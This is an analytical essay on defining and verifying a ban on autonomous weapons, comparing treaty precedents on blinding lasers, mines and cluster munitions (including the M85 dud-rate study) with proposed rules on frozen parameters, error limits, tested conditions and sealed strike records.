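Negotiators have defined forbidden weapons by the purpose of their design, by how often they fail, and by physical features such as weight. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines applies whether or not a mine does what its maker intended. Negotiators developed these methods for hardware, so they may not help a drafter who finds "capable of diverging" unworkable.

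### Design purpose

States adopted a protocol on blinding lasers in Vienna on 13 October 1995, as Doswald-Beck (1996) records in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Its text, in the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995), prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions", so a state can't exempt a blinding laser by adding another function. The ban covers people who see with the naked eye or through glasses.

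The word "designed" leaves a larger gap. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* pointed out that armies may still use lasers against optical equipment. Such a laser might blind a soldier looking through a gun sight. The protocol treats that as a side effect and, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, requires only feasible precautions against it. The narrow wording probably helped win over the United States, whose delegate had argued nine months earlier that the harm any such protocol did to legitimate uses of lasers would outweigh its benefits.

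The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty also defines the weapon it bans by its design. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) quotes its definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine that a soldier sets off by remote control falls outside the definition. A year earlier, the CCW's amended protocol on mines had used the phrase "primarily designed". The 1997 negotiators dropped "primarily" so that a manufacturer could not escape the ban by claiming that a mine had some other main purpose.

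The word "designed" in the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine still left room for a dispute about anti-vehicle mines. Most of these explode only under the weight of a vehicle, but some have a tripwire, or a tilt rod that fires the mine when something, such as a person walking through long grass, pushes it over. The ICRC, many campaigners and a number of member states hold that a mine with such a fuse is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. Other members, including Britain, have held that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines at all. "Designed" can refer to how the fuse works or to what the manufacturer hoped to destroy, so the same mine can be banned under one reading and allowed under the other.

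The tractor strike raises a similar question, since the drone's makers wanted it to attack armoured vehicles but its recogniser also responds to at least one tractor. Engineers can at least settle the facts about a mine by pushing the rod and measuring the force, but nobody can list all the objects that the drone's recogniser would score above 0.9.

A purpose test has a more basic weakness as a substitute for the divergence rule. People worry about behaviour nobody wanted, so a ban on weapons "specifically designed" to diverge would cover nothing. A purpose test could still cover deliberate choices. If engineers label pictures of people as targets, those labels are evidence of the weapon's purpose, much as a tripwire is. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound, and a purpose test would suit that ban fairly well. It also wants to prohibit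 complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms would produce unpredictable effects, but a purpose test would be little help there.

### Failure rates

The amended mines protocol, adopted in 1996, also sets numerical limits. Aircraft and artillery can scatter mines over areas that nobody maps accurately, so the protocol requires these remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to stop working by themselves. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inoperable, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only 1% of those.

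These limits are fairly easy to test because the mechanism only has to disable the mine by a deadline, without recognising anything. Engineers could leave 3,000 mines in a field for 120 days, and if none still worked, they would have good evidence of compliance, although no outside body runs such tests. But the annex requires only that the mines be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, so a state whose mines did worse in war could argue that the mines still complied.

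A rate works better than a purpose as a test of learned behaviour because it measures results, however the system produces them. A treaty could require that no more than one in 10,000 civilian vehicles set off the drone. That would protect civilians only if trial results were a reasonable guide to results in war. The best-documented test of that assumption involves the M85, a small Israeli bomblet.

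### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground for years, where they kill farmers and children. In 2007, while many governments were working towards a ban, Germany proposed a CCW protocol that would have allowed "reliable" and "accurate" cluster munitions for ten years. "Reliable" meant a failure rate of no more than 1%, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the ban by a UN researcher who attended the talks (Borrie, 2009).

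The M85 seemed to show that manufacturers could meet such a limit. It weighs 292 grams, and a typical artillery shell holds 49 of them. Unlike an ordinary bomblet, which explodes on impact or not at all, the M85 has a second, slow-burning fuse that should set it off a few seconds after landing if the impact fuse fails. Ynetnews reported that its maker, Israel Military Industries, claimed a failure rate below 1%. When British forces fired more than 100,000 of them in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%.

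*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared such claims with how the bomblet had performed in war. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bomblets. Norway had tested its own stock in 2006 by firing 192 shells at a flat gravel range, where sensors recorded every explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11%) failed. The failure rate was 0.92% with a smaller propellant charge and 1.47% with a larger one, which spins the shell faster and damages more bomblets as they leave it.

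Israel had fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 2006 summer war with Hezbollah but had not released figures on how many or where, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from what lay on the ground. Each shell leaves an empty casing, usually a crater where the casing lands, and a base that falls off as the bomblets come out. The researchers multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of bomblets in each. At four sites, a clearance team searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil, photographing each dud and recording its position. The researchers calculated a failure rate only where they could determine the number of shells from the evidence.

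| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | at most 4 | at most 196 | at least 19 | at least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together these sites had 42 duds from about 392 bomblets, roughly 11%, almost ten times the rate in the Norwegian test. The figures exclude shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low. Three such shells at CBU 601 Alpha left another 43 duds, and including them would raise that site's rate to 25%.

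King and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased, because they chose sites from a list of places where people had already found unexploded bomblets. If the true rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds (0.99^49), and a place hit only by such shells would never have reached the list. But this bias can't explain the results, because at a true rate of 1%, and if bomblets fail independently, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. The average for all of Lebanon is less certain. At another site, a different clearance group estimated 1.5% to 3% after a partial search and recommended a fuller one. Norwegian People's Aid concedes in its slides that the true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate, but finds little support for a figure as low as 1%.

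Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the campaign for a ban, so it had an interest in the result. But the ministry was also publicising a flaw in a weapon that Norway's own army held, and the report gives the number of shells and duds behind each rate.

The problem had not shown up on the Norwegian range because the ground there was hard. Nearly every bomblet that armed itself exploded on impact, so only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets relied on the self-destruct fuse, which failed in nine of them. Without the device, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. In Lebanon, about half the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both of their fuses had failed. Conditions there were still fairly favourable, with mostly hard ground and trained gun crews who were not under fire.

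A similar gap appeared in 2023, when the United States sent Ukraine shells containing older types of bomblet. The Pentagon had promised a failure rate of no more than 2.35%. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* gives 20% or more as a realistic failure rate for these types, based on Norwegian People's Aid's clearance work elsewhere.

The M85 was a mechanical device with a fixed design, yet a test of more than 9,000 of them was still misleading because it barely used the part in question. Engineers who test a recogniser over open country could make the same mistake, since few of their pictures would show anything like a half-covered tractor. Unlike the fuse designers, they would also need to run new trials after every software update that changes the parameters.

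Outsiders would also find it harder to check the drone's error rate after a war. The team in Lebanon could calculate a percentage because each shell held 49 bomblets and the duds stayed where they fell. Investigators could count the tractors that drones had destroyed, and perhaps work out what share of all strikes hit the wrong target. They could not count the civilian vehicles that the drones had seen and correctly ignored unless the drones' owner handed over the flight records. Without that number, they could not tell whether the drones had kept to a limit of one in 10,000.

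### From a failure rate to a list of features

King and colleagues presented their findings in Vienna in December 2007, at a conference with 138 registered states. The draft treaty defined cluster munitions broadly, banned them all and left three blank spaces for exemptions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to make a case for it. France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued that accuracy and reliability should decide which weapons were acceptable. Borrie judges that the M85 report "effectively won the burden of proof battle" against such exemptions, but at the next conference Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland still defended submunitions with mechanical self-destruct devices.

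The report was one of several influences. In Vienna, the ICRC objected that governments were misusing its words about inaccurate and unreliable weapons, and many developing countries wanted no exemptions at all. Low failure rates also looked less reassuring once people converted them into numbers of unexploded bomblets. By one estimate, Israel had fired four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

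Some manufacturers and governments used an even weaker measure, the "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds that have armed themselves. King and colleagues give the example of 5,000 bomblets that leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7%, so the weapon passes a 1% limit under the second measure. A treaty's definition of "failure" can therefore change the result tenfold for the same weapon. Unarmed duds, which the hazardous dud rate treats as harmless, can also be dangerous. When Norwegian researchers put 133 of them into cement mixers to imitate rough handling, 32 exploded.

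One provision of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which negotiators completed in Dublin in May 2008, exempts a munition from the ban only if it meets all five listed conditions. The convention contains no failure rate. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, describes how New Zealand's ambassador, Don MacKay, heard the case for each proposed exemption in open meetings and often asked King for a technical opinion. This process produced the five conditions, which *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010) reproduces on the British government's legislation website.

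| Condition in Article 2(2)(c) | The M85 and its shell | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 | Count them |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | 292 grams | Weigh one |
| Each is "designed to detect and engage a single target object" | It has no sensor for finding targets | Look for a sensor and read the design documents |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | It has a burning fuse | Open one |
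| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | It has none | Open one |

The M85 fails every condition, and a technician could establish this in an afternoon without test-firing it. The numerical limits stand in for the harm that concerned negotiators, since a shell with fewer than ten submunitions cannot leave 49 duds. They also reflect bargaining. The convention's basic definition covers only submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms, and Borrie reports that French officials took an interest in a weight rule partly because it might let them keep a missile for attacking runways. The list of conditions was also meant to exempt sensor-fuzed shells, which release a few large submunitions that search for vehicles.

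The condition about detecting a target is the only one of the five that concerns recognition, and it depends on what the submunition was designed to do. A submunition that mistook a tractor for a tank would still qualify, as long as its makers had designed it to engage single targets. The negotiators did not try to measure how well a weapon recognises things, although they could count or weigh almost everything else.

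A list of features is hard to adapt to learned behaviour for the same reason. Two drones with different parameters can look identical, weigh the same and contain the same chips, even though only one would attack the tractor. A technician can also replace a drone's parameters in minutes, including after an inspection, whereas a shell with 49 bomblets keeps them until somebody rebuilds it. Physical limits can still reduce the damage from a mistake, although they don't show whether the drone can recognise a tank. A small warhead destroys less, and a battery that lasts 40 minutes keeps a drone from searching all day, whatever software it carries.

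### Treaties without inspectors

Supporters of a divergence rule can reply that it is unreasonable to demand perfect verification. Neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions has a permanent inspectorate, and mines are easy to stockpile in secret. Yet the Mine Ban Treaty had more than 150 members within ten years. When France signed the cluster munitions convention, it withdrew a shell that held 63 bomblets with self-destruct devices and promised to destroy its stock. States banned blinding lasers before anyone had used one in war. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions also create a stigma that can influence governments and armed groups outside a treaty.

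This record is a good answer to anyone who would reject a treaty merely because states might cheat. But cluster munitions and blinding lasers were relatively easy to give up. France's own review had found most of its cluster munitions to be of limited use, and few armies depended on blinding lasers. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, thinks that regulating autonomous weapons is feasible but hard, partly because their military value makes them hard to give up and partly because regulating them requires new diplomatic language.

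Some governments have also left weapons treaties as the threat of war in Europe has grown. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says the organisation republished the M85 report after Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention and others considered doing so. It says no submunition can achieve a failure rate as low as 1% in combat, and rejects claims that newer self-destruct devices have solved the problem. By early 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the Mine Ban Treaty.

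These departures are a setback for the treaties, but they show that the definitions constrained governments. A government that wanted anti-personnel mines could not plausibly claim that its mines fell outside the definition, so it had to withdraw publicly and explain why. Under a rule against weapons "capable of diverging", a government that wanted to keep the tank-hunting drone could interpret "capable" to permit it and remain a member.

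## Narrower rules and who could check them

Supporters of the divergence rule worry about four things: weapons that rewrite themselves, weapons used in places where nobody has tested them, weapons that make too many mistakes, and commanders who don't know what they have launched. A drafter could write a separate rule for each worry without using the word "diverging", and each rule would treat the tank-hunting drone differently.

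### No change without human approval

A rule against self-modification might read:

> No one may use an autonomous weapon whose fitted parameters or mission limits can change after activation, unless a named person approves each change.

Engineers can check the parameters by computing

h = H(θ)

where H is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single digit of a single parameter produces a completely different code, and with a good choice of H nobody knows how to construct a second file that gives the same one. If the codes at take-off and landing match, the parameters were the same at both times. A drone that hits its target never lands, however, so the main evidence has to come from the design. Reviewers would look for parameters and mission limits stored in memory that the flight software cannot overwrite.

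The drone complies with this rule on both flights, including the one on which it destroys the tractor. A far worse weapon would also comply, as long as its parameters stayed frozen. For example, if every tracked vehicle in a recogniser's training pictures was a tank, the recogniser might send its drone into every excavator it detected.

The word "parameters" is also too narrow for some systems. An agent built on a language model can have frozen parameters and still write notes during a mission that affect what it does later. A drafter could extend the rule to any stored information that affects the choice of target, but then somebody would have to approve each field that a drone remembers having searched. Approval also means little without a test, because an officer can't tell how a system will behave by reading a file of 50 million new numbers.

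### Only in tested conditions

Another rule would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon only in conditions that the state has declared and tested, and would require the weapon to stop attacking when it leaves those conditions. The evidence would be the declaration, the test records for each condition, and a flight log to compare with both.

The result depends largely on how finely the state describes the conditions. If it declared "open country in summer", the commander broke the rule by sending the drone over hedged farmland, even before the drone struck anything, but if it declared "temperate countryside", the commander complied. A fine description soon requires a great deal of testing. Four seasons, five kinds of terrain, three bands of altitude, four levels of light and five kinds of weather make 1,200 combinations. Running 3,000 failure-free trials in each, enough to support a failure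 rate of 0.1%, would take 3.6 million trials. Testers would have to group the combinations and assume, for example, that fog over farmland causes no problems beyond those that fog and farmland cause separately.

Conditions can also change between launch and attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation located 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the state had tested the swarm only against formations in the open, the commander would have complied at launch, but the swarm would have to detect for itself that the tested conditions no longer held.

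The rule has a large gap because it requires a system to be tested but not to pass. A state could test a patrol drone in a mock city, find that it attacks one in ten delivery vans, and then use it in real cities without breaking the rule.

### A limit on named errors

A maximum failure rate would close that gap. For example:

> In the conditions listed in the annex, an autonomous weapon shall attack no more than one in 10,000 civilian vehicles that come within view of its sensors.

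As calculated earlier, the state would need to test the drone on about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. The tractor strike alone would not be a breach.

A weapon can meet a limit on its average error rate and still attack every civilian vehicle of one type. If one civilian vehicle in 20,000 is a particular model of school bus, a weapon that attacks every one of those buses and no other civilian vehicle has an error rate of half the permitted maximum. Negotiators could set a separate limit for each type of vehicle, but testing 50 types with 30,000 vehicles each would require 1.5 million vehicles, and testers are unlikely to find 30,000 examples of a rare bus.

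### Effects that a user can anticipate and limit

The remaining rule, suggested by the negotiators' ban on unpredictable effects, is that nobody may launch an autonomous weapon unless they can anticipate what it may strike and limit the harm as the law of war requires. The evidence concerns the commander as much as the machine. It consists of the test results the commander had read, what reconnaissance showed, and the limits the commander set.

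Suppose reconnaissance finds 400 farm vehicles in the box, and tests on similar vehicles gave one false alarm per 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one farm vehicle would trigger a dive is

1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 33%

unless the drone finds a tank first. The commander cannot know which tractor is at risk but can foresee a one in three chance of hitting one. Waiting until evening, when perhaps 40 vehicles are still out, would reduce it to about 4%. A commander who launched at midday anyway would probably break this rule. But the calculation needs a false-alarm rate measured in similar conditions. Without the work that the rules on tested conditions and error rates would require, the commander is guessing.

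This rule would still allow some dangerous weapons, such as a battery that fires on any foreign military vehicle crossing a tense border. Its user can predict exactly what it will do, and the direct damage is small, but it could start a war by destroying a lost patrol.

### Regulators that compare a product with its declared baseline

Civilian regulators already deal with learned systems that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medical devices, including software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant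 change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

The baseline here is a range of versions rather than one file of parameters. A similar plan for the drone might let its engineers retrain the recogniser every month on new pictures of tanks, if each version passes a fixed test on civilian vehicles and nobody adds a new type of target.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. A system may keep learning after it is sold if the provider set out the changes in advance. The Act excludes systems used only for military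 purposes, so it is only a possible model for a rule on weapons.

Both schemes would allow planned retraining for snow, and both would require reassessment of a drone that had begun to target supply trucks. Neither would treat the tractor strike as a change, because the product was the same as the one assessed. This limitation comes from using a clear baseline. The FDA handles bad outcomes separately, through reports of injuries and malfunctions, and it has powers over manufacturers that no international body has over an army.

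### The Pentagon's directive and the bills in Congress

The closest military equivalent is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023. It covers weapons from design through testing to use. Under that version, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved.

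The directive's central standard is looser. Weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Just Security notes that this phrase has no formal definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The 2023 provisions may therefore not last. Yearly revision helps a military keep up with technology, but it also lets the military change the baseline whenever it finds it inconvenient.

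Three days after the memorandum, U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which would put many of these requirements into law. Each weapon's design would have to include limits on its actions, targets, area, time and context, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". A weapon that could not finish an attack within its limits would have to break off until people had evaluated the problem. The Pentagon would have to monitor its weapons continuously, as far as possible, for changes in design or surroundings that call for new tests or a new legal review. The bill would also require a new review of any variant that differs "materially" in the respects that the directive lists.

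The HALO Act would have required the drone that flew over the eastern fields to be designed to break off its search at the boundary. It would do less to prevent the strike on the tractor. Under the bill, a weapon must obtain a commander's review before using force against a target nobody has authorised, but the drone could request a review only if some part of it detected that the tractor was not a tank. The bill classifies the strike as an "unintended engagement" because it defines that term by what human operators intended. It sets no maximum rate for such strikes, though it would require a Pentagon official to write "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the department's ethical principles.

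Its clause on lost communications leaves unclear whether this drone may keep searching for and attacking targets while jammed. A weapon that loses its link may not attack targets, or classes of target, that an operator has not previously selected. The drone is allowed to continue if choosing "armoured vehicles" before launch counts as selecting a class, but not if the clause requires someone to have picked out the actual vehicle.

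According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee based its provisions in the fiscal 2027 defence bill largely on a different proposal, a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and took substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly. The committee's text would require ways for an operator to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected targets, and a central store of data on failures and near misses. It would also write the directive's review process into law. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon and would mainly require it to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind.

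POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, reported on 18 September that the House had passed its bill by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's bill had failed to reach the floor in a vote of 50 to 46, but negotiators from the two chambers could still work from the committee's text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The autonomy provisions had got further than the HALO Act by passing a committee with Republican support, but they had not become law.

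### The state's own review

Whatever the rule, the first reviewers to apply it would work for the government that wants the weapon. Only a minority of the parties to Additional Protocol I are known to have a regular procedure for Article 36 reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

These reviewers have the best evidence because they can read the parameters, question the engineers and order another test. But outsiders seldom see the results and cannot tell a strict review from a lenient one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo its senior review. The Pentagon had either built nothing that met the criteria or read them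 narrowly.

Congress has begun to ask for more. The enacted defence act for 2026 has a section on giving notice of waivers of the directive. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises the section as adding provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law. In June 2026, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that enemies manipulate weapons into hitting civilians or friendly troops.

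Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) expresses little confidence in self-restraint, and treats the Pentagon's rejection in February of Anthropic's limits on military use as a clear sign that meaningful safeguards were unlikely to survive. A contract dispute is weak evidence of how weapons reviewers do their work, and the budget is better evidence. Liang reports that the Senate committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons against realistic opponents, in a year when the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

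Frequent updates make review even harder. If engineers retrain a recogniser every week, a reviewer has to deal with 52 versions of the same weapon each year. An FDA-style plan would help, because the reviewer could approve the method and the pass mark once, then check only that each version met them.

### Inspectors and secret parameters

A treaty could instead provide for inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The earliest detailed plan came from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. They proposed a ban on weapons that select and attack targets on their own, with an exception for some defences against incoming missiles and shells, and a treaty organisation to conduct inspections and inquiries. But a remotely controlled weapon might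 need only a software switch to become autonomous, and they did not expect inspectors to find such a hidden mode by reading code. They thought proving its absence was "virtually impossible" and that states would consider the attempt far too intrusive.

States also have a legitimate reason for secrecy. An enemy that obtained the drone's parameters could use the method described earlier for adversarial examples to compute camouflage patterns against it. To protect the parameters, inspectors could bring their own pictures and have the state run the recogniser on a sealed machine that reveals only whether each picture would trigger a dive. They would need new pictures every time, because a state that knew the old ones could train the recogniser on them. A state could also use cryptographic techniques called zero-knowledge proofs to show that its network gave a certain answer to a certain picture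 without revealing the network, but these are slow for large networks.

Updates after an inspection are a bigger problem, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. Forbidding updates would not work, because an army will want to retrain its system at once if the enemy repaints its tanks.

Hashes offer a partial answer. A state could deposit the hash of each version, together with its test results, before using it. The inspectorate would then hold a dated list of codes from which nobody could recover the parameters. If investigators later recovered a drone intact and managed to read its memory, they could check whether its version was on the list. A match would prove only that the state had declared that version, not whether the version confuses tractors with tanks.

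### Sealed records and inquiries after a strike

Gubrud and Altmann thought inspection could not prove that a system had no autonomous mode, so they concentrated on proving after an attack that a person had ordered it. The operator's console would record what it showed the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. When the operator ordered the attack, the system would compute a hash of this record. A device with publicly known hardware and software, which they called a "glass box", would store the hash with the time.

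A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired and receive the code from the console. Inspectors would visit periodically to collect the codes, while the state kept the records. If somebody later had good grounds to suspect an illegal attack, the treaty organisation could ask for the record and recompute its hash. A hash that didn't match the collected code would reveal tampering, and a shot recorded before the operator's command could not have resulted from it.

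A case in Libya showed the need for a record that outsiders can check. A 2021 UN report described government forces attacking convoys and retreating fighters with a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that had no data link to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. No outsider had a record that could settle the question.

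Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would ban the tank-hunting drone because nobody approves its dive. Their sealing method could still be used to check compliance with the narrower rules if the record held the commander's limits, a hash of the model's parameters, and the pictures, scores and positions from the last minute of flight. After the tractor strike, an inquiry could confirm that the drone was inside its box, that the score was 0.94 and that the model was the version reviewers had approved. Investigators would still have to examine the wreckage to learn that the target was a tractor.

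The method has practical limits. The drone destroys its log when it dives, so it must send the record out first, and an enemy may be jamming its signal. A hash proves that nobody has altered a record since it was sealed, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. A secret weapon that a state never registered would have no glass box.

Since 2013, keeping records has gained wider acceptance than letting outsiders verify them. The HALO Act and the Senate committee's text would both require records of target selection, but the Pentagon would hold them. In Geneva, the word "traceability" was dropped at the September 2026 session.

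### Who has to prove what

For some of these rules, the burden of proof would decide the case. Suppose a treaty allows the drone to attack one in 10,000 civilian vehicles, and it attacks one of the 10,000 that independent testers show it. The state cannot prove compliance, because the 95% upper limit on the drone's error rate is about 4.7 in 10,000. An accuser cannot prove a breach either, since that would take about four such attacks, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses.

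Before a weapon enters service, the burden of proof belongs with the state, which has the parameters and the test range and decides whether to deploy. After a strike, it would be fair to split the burden. An accuser would first produce evidence that an autonomous weapon had hit something protected, such as drone fragments in a burnt tractor. The state would then have to produce the sealed record, and if it refused, the inquiry could presume a breach. Otherwise, a government would have an incentive to destroy its logs. But the presumption could also lead to a finding against a government because an enemy had jammed the transmission, so the inquiry would need some way to excuse records lost in good faith.

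Some rules leave more room for dispute than others. Investigators can detect a change in the parameters by comparing two short codes, and once they have both, there is little to disagree about. People will always have to use judgement to decide what a commander could anticipate, and the logs can only reduce the disagreement.

### The case for a broad ban

Supporters of a broad ban could argue that all this helps their case. Every narrow rule above permits some harmful weapon, and a government's lawyers would quickly find the gap. Narrow rules may also make weapons seem respectable. An army whose drone meets an official error limit can call the drone approved and excuse the next tractor it hits as an error within that limit.

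A simple prohibition can also work with little verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, although neither ban has a compliance system. They argue that an early declaration against fully autonomous weapons would set a norm and allow time to work out detailed limits. They expect that militarily powerful weapons of this kind would need extensive trials under full autonomy, which a state would find hard to hide once a treaty had made them plainly illegal. Officers and engineers would know about the trials, and the treaty would oblige them to refuse to take part and to report them.

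These are good arguments for a broad ban, but not for wording it as "capable of diverging". Stigma depends on people recognising a violation. Anyone can understand the accusation that a machine chose a human target with nobody's approval, and a sealed record could help to refute it. The accusation that a weapon was capable of diverging could apply to nearly any weapon with complex software, so it would not single anyone out for shame. In Gubrud and Altmann's own ban, as in the negotiators' working description, "capable" refers to selecting and attacking targets.

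Their ban would also require many governments to give up more than they are willing to. It would outlaw the drone even over an empty desert, where it endangers no civilians, and armies already use similar weapons. Just Security mentions the Russian V2U, which can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. The Senate committee wants more such technology, which suggests that Washington would oppose a ban.

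The narrow rules leave smaller gaps if a treaty adopts them together. An error limit covers both the frozen recogniser that attacks excavators and the patrol drone that attacks delivery vans. A commander who has read that a weapon strikes every school bus of one model can anticipate the result, and has no defence for using it near schools. Only the border battery falls outside all four rules, because its danger comes from where a government puts it. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed state representatives in confidence, found that governments weigh more options than their public statements suggest, and that the debate can wrongly seem to be only about whether to negotiate a binding treaty. A treaty that combines the rules might therefore find more support than the speeches in Geneva suggest, at least among states that would let somebody else hold the hashes.
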